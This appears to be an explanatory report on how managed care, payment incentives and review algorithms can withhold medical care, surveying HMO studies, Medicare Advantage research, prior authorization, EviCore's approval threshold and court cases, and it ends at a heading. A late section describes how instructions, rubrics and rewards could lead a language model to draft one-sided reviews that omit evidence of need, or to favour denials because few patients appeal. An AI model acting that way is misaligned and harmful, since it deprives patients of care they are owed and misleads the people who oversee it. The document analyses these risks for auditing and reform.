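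*A Controlled Trial of the Effect of a Prepaid Group Practice* (Manning, Leibowitz and colleagues, 1984) compared 1,149 people assigned to the cooperative with 431 who could see any fee-for-service doctor. Care was free in both groups. The cooperative's patients had about 40% fewer hospital admissions, and spending on them was about 25% lower. They saw doctors about as often as the other group and had more preventive visits. A further 733 people who were already members of the cooperative used about as much care as the newcomers, so its low costs did not seem to come from having healthier members.

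Whether patients did worse in an HMO depended on their income and their health at the start. *Comparison of Health Outcomes at Health Maintenance Organization with Those of Fee-for-Service* (Ware, Brook and Rogers, 1986) followed 1,673 people for three or five years. People who were neither poor nor ill at the start came to no harm in the HMO. High-income people who began with health problems did better there, with lower cholesterol and better ratings of their general health. Low-income people who began with health problems did worse, with more days ill in bed and more serious symptoms than similar people with free fee-for-service care. They also had a higher risk of dying than those in fee-for-service plans that charged patients part of the cost. The full report, *Health Outcomes for Adults in Prepaid and Fee-for-Service Systems of Care* (Ware, Brook and colleagues, 1987), concluded that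 people who were not poor should be encouraged to join HMOs, but that poor people with health problems seemed to be better off elsewhere.

This is strong evidence about one HMO in one city, but weaker evidence about a modern Medicare Advantage plan. The experiment included nobody over 65, and only a small share of participants were both poor and ill. The cooperative's own doctors also decided who went into hospital. An insurer that instead refuses requests from doctors it doesn't employ may not save the same amount or remove the same care.

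### Older and poorer patients with chronic illness

The Medical Outcomes Study looked at the people the RAND experiment had mostly left out. John Ware, who had also led the RAND work on health outcomes, and his colleagues followed 2,235 patients in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles from 1986 to 1990. All had chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. They answered 36 questions about their health at the beginning and end of the four years. Los Angeles Times' *Ill Elderly and Poor Fare Worse in HMOs, Study Says* (1996) gives the share whose health declined:

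| Patients | HMO | Fee-for-service |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 54% | 28% |
| Poor | 33% | 5% |
| Both | 68% | 27% |

Most other patients did about as well in either system. The study did not assign patients to a system at random, so those in HMOs may have been heading for a steeper decline anyway. The HMO trade group objected that the researchers had relied on questionnaires without medical examinations, and that HMOs had improved since 1990. Ware replied that the pressure on HMOs to cut costs had only begun by then. Another study in the same issue of the journal found that patients with rheumatoid arthritis did equally well in both systems.

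The differences are very large, and the result for poor patients agrees with the randomised experiment. Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (1999), in *Quality of Care in Investor-Owned vs Not-for-Profit HMOs*, described a similar pattern in the wider literature. Studies of managed care generally found similar outcomes for the average healthy member, but most, though not all, found worse outcomes for people who were seriously ill, mentally ill or poor. Himmelstein and Woolhandler campaign for public insurance, but they acknowledge the studies that found otherwise.

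### Putting doctors at risk

Many HMOs in the 1980s passed part of their financial risk to doctors. An HMO might hold back some of each doctor's pay and return it at the end of the year only if hospital spending had stayed within budget. Alan Hillman of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 302 HMOs and concluded that some of these incentives, especially in combination, created conflicts of interest that could harm care (Los Angeles Times' *HMO Incentives May Peril Patient Care, Report Says*).

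Hillman, Pauly and Kerstein (1989) found that HMOs that paid doctors by capitation or salary had lower hospitalisation rates than those that paid per service. Members made fewer outpatient visits where doctors bore financial risk individually, or where a deficit in the hospital budget could cost doctors more than the pay already withheld. Penn LDI's *Physician Financial Incentives in Managed Care* describes this as the first study to document such a pattern across HMOs. The 1989 study compared HMOs that may have differed in other ways, and it did not measure whether patients were worse off.

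In *Incentives in HMOs*, Gaynor, Rebitzer and Taylor used one HMO network's contracts and internal spending records. They estimated that a typical doctor gained 10 cents for each dollar of care patients did not use, and that doctors responded by cutting spending by about 5% on average. At that rate, a doctor who decided against the ten extra nursing-facility days in the earlier example would gain about $500, and the plan would save about $5,000.

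The $500 may still be the more worrying sum, because it goes to the person advising the patient. GAO warned in the late 1980s that the greatest threat to quality came from arrangements that shifted much of the risk to doctors or tied rewards closely to individual treatment decisions. Medicare now limits such incentive pay. When a reward is spread over hundreds of doctors and thousands of patients, each doctor has much less reason to withhold care from any one patient.

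### A fixed payment for each hospital stay

In 1983 Medicare stopped reimbursing hospitals for their costs and began paying a fixed sum per admission, based mainly on the diagnosis. A hospital could now keep whatever it saved by discharging a patient earlier. A RAND team led by Katherine Kahn examined the records of 14,012 Medicare patients hospitalized before or after the change with one of five conditions, including hip fracture. The average stay fell by 24%. After adjustment for how sick patients were on admission, deaths within 30 days fell from 16.5% to 15.4%, and deaths within 180 days hardly changed.

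In a companion paper, Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues (1990) looked at the patients' condition at discharge. Among patients discharged to their own homes, the share who were medically unstable, with a problem such as a fever or a new irregular heartbeat, rose from 10% before the change to 15% afterwards. Among all discharged patients, 16% of the unstable ones died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the stable ones.

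Both findings can be true. If instability caused the whole six-point difference in deaths, an extra 5% of patients going home unstable would mean about three more deaths per 1,000 patients. The true figure is likely lower, since unstable patients were probably sicker to begin with. Medical care was improving over the same years, which could easily have hidden an increase of that size. A before-and-after comparison of average death rates therefore can't rule out harm to the patients whose stays became too short.

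### Nursing-facility and rehabilitation care

Research on post-acute care comes closest to the current disputes. Peter Huckfeldt and colleagues (2017) compared Medicare Advantage and Original Medicare patients who left the same hospitals after a joint replacement, a stroke or heart failure. The Medicare Advantage patients received less intensive care in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. They were also less likely to return to hospital and more likely to go back to living at home.

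*Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) found that plan members with hip fracture, the condition in our example, spent 5.1 fewer days in nursing facilities and received fewer minutes of therapy, but were more likely to return home successfully. An analysis of three large insurers found 56% fewer nursing-facility days among plan members, which may reflect fewer stays as well as shorter ones.

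Healthier people tend to join plans, and some members leave when they become ill, so the plans' good results could partly reflect who is in them. Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, tried to account for this using the plans' rapid growth between 2015 and 2021. They compared changes over time among 2021 plan members who would probably have been in Original Medicare in 2015 with changes among similar people who had stayed in Original Medicare. Nursing-facility stays initially averaged about 40 days in the plan group and about 36 in the other group, and they shortened by 6.3 days more in the plan group. People in the plan group were slightly more likely to go to a facility at all. Their readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower and their death rate 0.3 points lower.

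The study began with 7.3 million patients, but its matching left large differences. In the plan group, 44% of the 2015 patients were also on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, compared with 21% of the 2021 patients. The researchers adjusted for this, so the results depend heavily on that adjustment. They also left out anyone who had been in hospital or received post-acute care in the previous 100 days, which excludes many of the frail patients for whom a shorter stay is most dangerous.

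A change in Ohio provides a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. The state's retirement system required its retirees to use a Medicare Advantage plan in 2015, then gave them a choice in 2016, and about three-quarters moved to Original Medicare. *Postacute Care for Medicare Advantage Enrollees Who Switched to Traditional Medicare* (Huckfeldt, Shier et al., 2024) studied those who had a stroke or a hip or leg fracture. The share admitted to rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive and expensive therapy than nursing facilities, was 5% in 2015 and then rose by 9.7 percentage points relative to other plan members in Ohio. The share receiving any post-acute care did not change. The plan had therefore been sending patients to cheaper care, and the difference was not due to healthier people choosing it.

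Huckfeldt and colleagues detected no change in readmissions or deaths within 30 days. But the estimate for deaths ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower to 4 percentage points higher after the switch, on a base of about 7%, so the study could have missed an important effect in either direction.

At $524 a day, the five-to-six-day cuts in the studies of shorter stays would save about $2.6 million to $3.1 million per 1,000 stays. A plan whose stays are 15 days shorter than those of similar Original Medicare patients can't use these studies to show that its cuts are safe.

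### Random assignment among Medicaid plans

Most states now pay private plans a fixed amount to cover people on Medicaid. New York City assigned people who did not choose a plan to one at random, which let Geruso, Layton and Wallace (2023) compare plans with the same benefits and out-of-pocket costs. Spending was at least 25% lower in the lowest-spending plan than in the highest-spending one, mainly because members received fewer services. The lower-spending plans cut low-cost, valuable care along with other services, and their members were less satisfied and had worse health by the study's measures. Since every plan received a fixed payment, the results show how widely risk-bearing plans can differ, but not what would have happened under fee-for-service.

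Fixed payment can also increase care if the previous system was restrictive. Texas moved some Medicaid patients into managed care and relaxed a strict limit on the number of prescriptions. *Health Care Rationing in Public Insurance Programs* (Layton, Maestas and colleagues, 2022) found that patients then received more high-value drugs and outpatient care and had fewer avoidable hospital stays. The programme also cost considerably more.

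### Prior authorization for drugs

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) isolates prior authorization for prescription drugs from other ways of controlling costs, which studies that compare whole plans can't do. It examines low-income people in Medicare's drug programme between 2007 and 2015, whom Medicare had reassigned to a random private drug plan when their old plan closed or became too expensive for the subsidy. About 91% stayed in the assigned plan. These patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so prices could not explain differences between plans. The paper compares use of the same drug in plans that required prior authorization for it and plans that did not.

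Requiring prior authorization for a drug cut the number of people who used it by 26.9%. About half of those who missed out took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. Some patients may have learned at the pharmacy that they needed approval and never gone back to the doctor.

Few of these losses would appear in an insurer's record of denials. If 100 people would use a drug without the restriction, about 73 would use it with the restriction. Brot and colleagues had no data on refusals, but they took 4% as a reasonable rate from earlier research. At that rate, doctors would submit about 76 requests and insurers would refuse three. Doctors would not request the drug for the other 24 people, so there would be no refusal to record. Even if insurers refused 15% of requests, slightly more than half of the lost use would involve no denial. A high approval rate is therefore poor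 evidence that a review process has little effect on care.

The restrictions saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork. It is much less certain whether the savings were worth it, because that depends on which drugs patients went without. Brot and colleagues estimated that patients would have been willing to pay about $56 a year for those drugs if the restrictions removed only the ones they valued least, and about $207 if the restrictions removed drugs at random. The restrictions had somewhat smaller effects on types of drugs with large expected benefits, which suggests some targeting of less valuable drugs. They had larger effects on older and non-white patients.

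The health results were inconclusive. The central estimate was a 3% fall in mortality for patients whose existing drugs all became restricted, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 14% rise. Original Medicare covered the hospital care of the patients in this study, so a drug plan that caused an admission would not have paid for it, and the insurer's share of the later loss was very low.

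Insurers had mostly restricted expensive drugs that few people take. In a simulation of prior authorization for every other covered drug, the paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved, and 91% of the patients who lost a drug took nothing in its place. The share of drugs that plans restricted or excluded, outside certain protected types, has since risen from 31.9% in 2011 to 44.4% in 2020, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. The favourable financial result may not hold for the restrictions added later.

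### Whether patients needed the missing care

This evidence may mean that much of the care had little value. Nursing facilities earn money from extra days under Original Medicare, so some of those days are probably unnecessary. Roy and colleagues conclude that some Original Medicare patients receive too much post-acute care. They point out that accountable care organizations and fixed payments for whole episodes of treatment have also reduced this care without a matching increase in harm. Those arrangements work without a plan that can refuse coverage, so the good results are less likely to come only from healthier people joining plans.

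Alternatively, the harm may fall on people and outcomes that most studies measure badly. Rehabilitation is meant to help patients walk, wash and dress, and a patient can fail to regain those abilities without dying or returning to hospital. *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage* (Achola, Stevenson and Keohane, 2023) used a national survey in which 2,357 older people described their own post-acute care. Among Medicare Advantage members, 63.1% said their functioning had improved during that care, compared with 71.7% in Original Medicare. These figures are not adjusted for health, and more of the plan members were in poor health or probably had dementia, so the plans may not be responsible for the whole gap.

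Two studies of home care show how unsettled the question is. Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, compared about 107,000 plan members with 178,000 similar Original Medicare patients. Plan members had fewer visits from nurses, therapists and aides, and were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care. Roy and colleagues, however, found that plan members were 2.5 percentage points more likely to improve during home care. The studies used different methods and different patients, and neither was randomized.

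Some apparently good outcomes also result partly from how they are measured. Several studies count days spent at home as a benefit. If a plan stops paying for a nursing facility and the patient leaves a week early, she gains seven days at home even if she can't get to the bathroom without her daughter's help. Huckfeldt and colleagues acknowledge this direct link between shorter stays and days at home, and Roy and colleagues note that shorter paid care may shift work to families. Evaluations of review tools therefore need to measure patients' function and unpaid help as well as days at home.

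The evidence suggests that cuts of this size are unlikely to cause a large rise in deaths or readmissions for a typical patient. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are both poor and ill, because a randomised experiment and a large observational study both suggest it, although the studies are decades old. The evidence on physical function is too mixed to support a confident conclusion.

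Average outcomes also can't show whether a particular denial was wrongful, and almost none of these studies checked patients' records against the coverage criteria. A federal inspector general did so in a 2022 report cited by Huckfeldt and colleagues, and found that Medicare Advantage plans had refused rehabilitation-hospital care that met the criteria.

### *Pegram v. Herdrich*

In 2000, the US Supreme Court considered whether a patient could challenge the incentive itself. Cynthia Herdrich belonged to an HMO in Illinois through her husband's employer. The HMO's doctors owned it and shared its profits at the end of the year. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass in Herdrich's abdomen but had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at an HMO-run facility more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst during the wait.

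Herdrich won $35,000 for malpractice. She also sued under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs most benefit plans run by private employers. Under ERISA, anyone who exercises control over such a plan has a fiduciary duty to act solely in the interest of its members. Herdrich argued that the doctors had broken this duty by rewarding themselves for limiting care.

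The Court rejected the claim unanimously. Justice David Souter wrote that an incentive to ration care was "the very point of any HMO scheme", because the organisation receives a fixed fee and bears the cost of treatment. Fee-for-service gives doctors the opposite incentive, so an HMO may have more burst appendixes but fewer unnecessary appendectomies. To separate good HMOs from bad ones, judges would have to decide how much medical risk society should accept in return for lower spending. The Court thought legislatures were better able to investigate and answer that question. Congress had promoted HMOs since 1973 and could restrict them to particular forms if it wished.

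The ruling covered only decisions in which a doctor, in judging what treatment a patient needs, also decides what the plan will cover. The Court held that Congress had not meant ERISA's fiduciary duty to apply to those decisions, partly because almost every malpractice case against an HMO doctor could otherwise become a federal lawsuit. The ruling was not a general approval of rationing, and patients could still bring malpractice claims under state law.

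In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Court limited this reasoning to doctors who treat the patient and those doctors' employers. An insurer that only decides whether an employer's plan will pay still generally acts as a fiduciary, and ERISA largely limits the patient to recovering the benefit itself. Neither case sets the rules for Medicare Advantage, which Congress and CMS regulate separately.

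## How a model comes to withhold care without being told to

The doctors in the HMO studies could see how a referral would affect their pay. A model isn't paid, so a payment incentive can affect its outputs only through the people who choose what it predicts, supply its training data, set its thresholds and decide whether to keep it. Many of these choices look like routine engineering, and staff can make them without meaning to deny anyone care.

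### Cost as a stand-in for need

Health systems and insurers use risk-prediction tools to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all enrolled in risk-based contracts. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-help programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

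The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's cost, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. The developer had excluded race from the inputs. Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were.

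Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

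Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business supplied the algorithm, to stop using the tool or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

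The payment contracts may not have caused the choice of label. Nonprofit hospitals, academics and government agencies have built similar tools, and Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money. But a risk-bearing buyer already tracks cost, so a tool that predicts cost well will look like a good tool. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional validity checks would have cleared the cost label. A patient the tool overlooks also receives no denial, because nobody has requested anything for her.

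An auditor can find this problem by checking whether patients with the same score are equally ill. The comparison need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used data from this case to test a method for choosing among labels, and reported that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one.

### An average applied to one patient

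Suppose five patients with broken hips need 10, 14, 18, 22 and 36 days in a nursing facility. They look alike in the data, so a model predicts the average, 20 days, for each. It overestimates the first three stays by a total of 18 days and underestimates the other two by the same total, so its errors average zero.

If the plan stops paying on day 20, the first three patients leave when they are ready, so the overestimates cost the plan nothing. The other two lose 2 days and 16 days, which saves the plan about $9,400 at $524 a day. The errors cancel out in the model's accuracy figures, but the patients whose stays were underestimated still lose care. The lawsuit over nH Predict includes an allegation of this kind. In a plan's records, the pattern would appear as many stays ending on or near the predicted day and few running past it.

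A single diagnosis can mislead in a similar way. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) describes a patient with chest discomfort whose most likely diagnosis, according to a model, is acid reflux. All the paper's numbers are invented for illustration.

| Possible cause | Probability | Risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days if this is the cause | Expected events among 1,000 such patients |
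|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or joint pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 20 |

The patient's overall risk is 5.57%. If the software passes on only the words "acid reflux", the next system will assign her the risk of someone known to have reflux, which is 0.1%. An insurer that covers a scan when the risk is at least 2% would refuse the scan, even though the model correctly picked the most likely diagnosis.

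Humpherys and Jones describe two other ways to reach the same refusal. A rule may receive only the two harmless diagnoses and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%, which again gives a risk of 0.1%. Or it may cover the scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not, and here the three serious causes have a combined probability of 30%. The error can also favour the patient, since listing only the serious causes in a request would raise the apparent risk to about 18%. An insurer has more reason to look for that error than for errors that save it the price of a scan.

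An auditor can check for the problem by following the patients the software labelled as having reflux. If they die more often than patients with confirmed reflux, the software is labelling some serious cases as reflux.

### Training on care that the plan has already cut

The example of the five hip patients also shows what can happen when a developer retrains a model on its own results. Suppose the plan caps stays at 20 days, retrains the model on the stays that follow, and uses the new average as the next cap. Each round has five new patients with the same needs as the first five.

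| Cap in force (days) | Stays the plan pays for | New average, which becomes the next cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, 14, 18, 20, 20 | 16.4 |
| 16.4 | 10, 14, 16.4, 16.4, 16.4 | 14.6 |
| 14.6 | 10, 14, 14.6, 14.6, 14.6 | 13.6 |

If this continued, the average would keep falling towards 10 days, the shortest stay in the group, even though patients were recovering no faster. The average falls because each version uses the previous version's cut-offs as evidence of how long patients need.

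The example simplifies real plans by assuming that patients' needs stay the same, that nobody gets past the cap, and that the developer trains only on the latest group and counts every shortened stay as complete. If every patient who needed more days than the cap allowed got back half the missing days, the average would settle at about 17.7 days instead. Keeping older records in the training data would slow the fall but not stop it. The arithmetic shows that a ratchet is possible, but it isn't evidence that any particular insurer has one.

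A developer can partly fix the data by recording a stay that the plan cut off on day 20 as "at least 20 days". Statisticians call such records censored and have standard methods for analyzing them. But if nobody stays past day 20, no method can determine from those records how much longer patients needed. The developer also needs data on some patients whose stays the plan did not limit, or a clinician's record of the day each patient stopped meeting the coverage criteria. Original Medicare patients could supply the longer stays, although facilities that earn money by the day may keep some of them too long.

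To detect a ratchet, an auditor can run successive versions of the model on the same set of old patient records. If each version predicts shorter stays than the last, a change in the patients cannot explain the difference.

Models that judge requests can inherit past restrictions too. Bair (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, warns of systems that use "what got paid before" as the guide to what the payer should cover now. Billing records reflect which patients could reach a specialist and which clinics knew how to document a request, as well as who needed care. A model trained on past requests would also learn nothing about patients for whom no request was made. In the study of drug restrictions by Brot and colleagues, these were probably most of the patients who went without a restricted drug.

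### Mistakes that never come back

A developer who wants to correct a review model needs examples of its mistakes. Successful appeals provide some, but most patients don't appeal.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as Y = ZY\*, where Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone observed that outcome and 0 otherwise, and Y is the recorded outcome. For denials, let Y\* be 1 if the denial was wrongful, and let Z be 1 if the patient appealed. A wrongful denial without an appeal then has Y = 0, the same as a correct denial. A developer who trains a model on Y and ignores Z teaches it to treat both denials as correct.

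In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 denials are overturned on appeal. If 300 of the 1,000 were wrongful, the training data will show an error rate of 8% instead of 30%, and 220 wrongful denials will count as good decisions.

The distortion is worse if some patients appeal more than others. Suppose 500 of the denials went to patients with relatives who could help them appeal, and 500 to patients without such help. In each group, 150 denials (30%) were wrong, but the first group won 75 appeals and the second won 5, so the recorded error rates are 15% and 1%. A model retrained on these records could deny the first group less often and the second more often.

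A payer can find mistaken approvals more easily than mistaken denials, because each approval produces a bill that staff can review. The training data may therefore record most of the errors that cost the payer money but few of those that saved it money. A buyer can ask the vendor how it labels denials that nobody appealed. If the vendor labels them "correct", the buyer should check them separately before accepting the vendor's accuracy figures. Bair notes that a low appeal rate may reflect sound decisions, but also the burden of appealing or a switch to other care.

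### Deciding which requests get a closer look

Many insurers say their software can only approve requests and that a clinician makes every denial. The software can still affect the number of denials, because someone decides how confident it must be before it approves a request without review.

The most detailed public account concerns EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in 2024 that EviCore's algorithm scores each request's chance of approval. It approves requests above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees said that the company could adjust the algorithm, which insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to review. For example, they said, EviCore could review requests that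 scored below 75%, or raise the threshold to 95% if it wanted more denials.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive. The algorithm scores 600 at 95% or above, 250 between 75% and 95%, and 150 below 75%. Reviewers refuse 60 of the lowest group and would refuse 30 of the middle group if they saw it. Raising the threshold for automatic approval from 75% to 95% increases denials from 60 to 90, with no change to the model, the coverage criteria or the reviewers. Some of the extra 30 may be requests the software would have approved by mistake, and others may be requests that met the criteria but that a hurried reviewer refused. One doctor who used to work at EviCore told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour.

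Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate, while others use a risk contract. Under a risk contract, if an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore keeps the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. Former employees said that when savings were too small to justify a contract, the company also adjusted the algorithm to increase them, without telling clients. It could also adjust the algorithm to reduce denials when doctors or employers complained about them.

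Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed approval of appropriate care and reduce paperwork. EviCore said it bases decisions solely on its clinical guidelines and does not interpret them differently for different clients. According to the statement, the teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and doctors can appeal. The statement also described savings as a natural result of better care and less waste.

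Most of this reply is compatible with the former employees' account. An algorithm that can only approve requests can still lead to more denials if it approves fewer of them, and separating the reviewers from the sales staff does not help if the threshold already determines which cases the reviewers see. The investigation drew on internal documents and dozens of interviews, but nearly all the interviewees were anonymous, and the report does not measure how many of the additional denials were wrongful. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard, although he found payment based on reducing claims troubling.

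Denial rates alone don't show whether a threshold was set for financial reasons. EviCore turned down almost 20% of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022, but it handles specialised and expensive services that may attract more doubtful requests. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF in which insurers' denial rates for 2025 ranged from 2% to 25%. Differences in thresholds, coverage criteria or the services each insurer reviews could each explain part of that range. Comparing a dated log of threshold changes with savings reports from the same months would provide much better evidence. If the threshold rises whenever savings fall short, the reason is probably financial.

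Closer review can also reduce the number of requests. EviCore told Vermont's Medicaid programme in 2019 that requests for heart scans had fallen by 38% in a little over a year. The company says such falls happen because doctors learn the latest evidence and order fewer inappropriate services, while doctors attribute them to the difficulty of fighting the company. A Vermont spokesperson said the state did not consider EviCore's recommendations unfair or unsound.

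Cigna has since started considering other arrangements for EviCore, including partnerships or a combination with another company. *Cigna weighs 'strategic alternatives' for prior auth, utilization management subsidiary*, in Becker's Payer Issues, reports that Cigna's incoming chief executive cited progress in standardizing and automating prior authorization. A new owner might not change the risk contracts or the threshold.

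### Keeping whichever version saves most

An insurer that chooses review models by how much money they save, like the plan that kept whichever discharge predictor led to shorter stays, can end up withholding care even if every vendor and engineer was trying to build an accurate model.

Suppose a plan tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 requests, and each makes 100 mistakes. Version A wrongly approves 50 requests and wrongly denies 50. Version B wrongly approves 20 and wrongly denies 80. Both are 90% accurate, but B approves 60 fewer requests. If each service costs $5,000, B spends $300,000 less before any appeals, and half of that comes from denying care the plan owed. A manager who sees only accuracy and savings will choose B and may believe it is better at finding waste.

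The more versions of a model the plan tries, the further the one it chooses is likely to lean towards denial, because each trial is another chance to find a model whose mistakes save money. Vendors have reason to meet this demand for savings. EviCore told insurers that they would save $3 in medical care and other costs for every $1 they spent on its services.

Complaints from users could counteract this pressure, but an insurer's staff don't suffer the consequences of a wrongful denial. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, examined 31 US lawsuits and reports of harm involving medical AI. After complaints about performance, developers or hospitals withdrew most of the poorly performing tools that doctors themselves used. Tools that private companies used to make decisions about patients stayed in use longer, often until patients sued. This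 fits the idea that buyers keep tools that work well for them. But Mansi and Riedl drew their cases from databases of lawsuits and harms, which would probably not include a tool that an insurer quietly dropped.

The record of rejected versions is the best place to look for this kind of selection. Comparing them with the version the plan adopted will show whether it turned down one with fewer wrongful denials because that version saved less money. A plan that never measured wrongful denials had no way to avoid selecting for them.

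### Instructions and rewards for language models

A company can steer a language model with ordinary sentences. For example, a plan might instruct its reviewing model to "identify patients who could recover in a lower-cost setting". Given the record of the woman with the broken hip, the model may list every sign that she could manage at home: she walked 20 feet, her pain is under control, and her daughter lives nearby. Each statement could be accurate, but the draft could still omit the therapist's note that she cannot get out of bed safely on her own, which is the evidence that she needs daily skilled care.

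Cost can also enter through a rubric, the list of points on which a person or another model grades the output. If the rubric gives marks for "savings opportunities identified", developers will tend to keep instructions that lead the model to identify more savings. A developer may also turn these grades into a reward, a number that training adjusts the model to increase. The trained model can then favour cheaper care even if its instructions never mention cost, so an auditor who reads only the instructions will miss it.

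Even a reward that leaves out cost can favour denial. Suppose the developer gives the model one point for each decision that stands and none for each one later reversed. Appeals reverse 8% of denials, while the plan's own auditors reverse 10% of approvals. A denial then earns 0.92 points on average and an approval 0.90. Denials score higher because few patients appeal, not because denials are more often right.

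Developers are already testing language models on the whole review process. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in healthcare administration, includes cases in which the patient's doctor has contested the payer's preliminary denial. The agent must defend or revise the decision in a simulated call, during which the doctor may raise clinical details that the earlier review did not emphasise. Rewarding agents for denials that survive such calls would train them to win arguments, whereas rewarding decisions that fit the coverage criteria would also train them to give way when the doctor is right.

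*CHI-Bench* bases each utilization-review task on a specific payer's medical policy. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can apply that policy, but the policy may be stricter than the contract or Medicare's rules allow. An auditor needs the instructions, the rubric, the reward and the policy. The auditor can then remove the references to cost, give the model the same patient record again, and see whether its answer changes.

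### Choice, selection and plain error

Losing ten days of care harms a patient equally whether or not anyone intended it. But people trying to prevent the next case need to know what caused this one, because a remedy that works for one cause can fail completely for another.

Sometimes a person chooses the aim. If the former employees' account of EviCore is accurate, managers raised the threshold because they wanted more savings. Retraining the algorithm would not help, since the same managers could also move the new algorithm's threshold. The remedy has to change their incentives or their authority, for example by ending the risk contract, giving control of the threshold to someone who does not gain from the savings, or penalising changes that have no clinical reason.

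In other cases nobody chose to withhold care, but the plan favored versions that saved money, and those versions withheld care. The manager who preferred version B only wanted a good model, and the developer who retrained on shortened stays may have thought newer data were better. An investigator who looks for a guilty person or an incriminating email may find neither and wrongly clear the model. Replacing the model with a more accurate one will not fix the problem for long if the plan keeps comparing versions by savings. The plan has to measure wrongful denials, correct the labels and refuse to adopt a version that increases wrongful denials. Similarly, the manufacturer of the algorithm in the Obermeyer study openly chose cost as the label for a plausible reason, nobody appears to have meant to deprive Black patients of help, and changing the label removed most of the bias.

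A model can also be merely inaccurate. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts a later test on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. It failed patients and wasted hospitals' time, so savings don't obviously explain why hospitals kept using it. Better data, recalibration or withdrawal may be enough then, because the buyer also wants the errors to stop. Someone still has to run the test, since a clinician who sees one alert at a time cannot easily tell how the model performs overall.

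To tell these cases apart, an auditor can start by comparing wrongful denials with wrongful approvals in a sample of decisions. A large excess of wrongful denials suggests that savings played a part, but it does not show that anyone intended it. Balanced errors do not clear the payer either, because a plan can use a balanced forecast in a one-sided way, as it did with the five hip patients. The auditor can then find out who changed the model, the threshold or the instructions, what figures they had, and what they rejected.

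Intent may affect the penalty, but it does not change what the payer owes the patient. New York's regulators took a similar view of discrimination, calling the Optum tool's results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). An unintended result can also become a deliberate one. If managers learn that a model's errors mostly take care away from patients, and keep using the model because it saves money, they have chosen that result, no matter who built the model or why.

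## The nH Predict lawsuit over nursing-facility care

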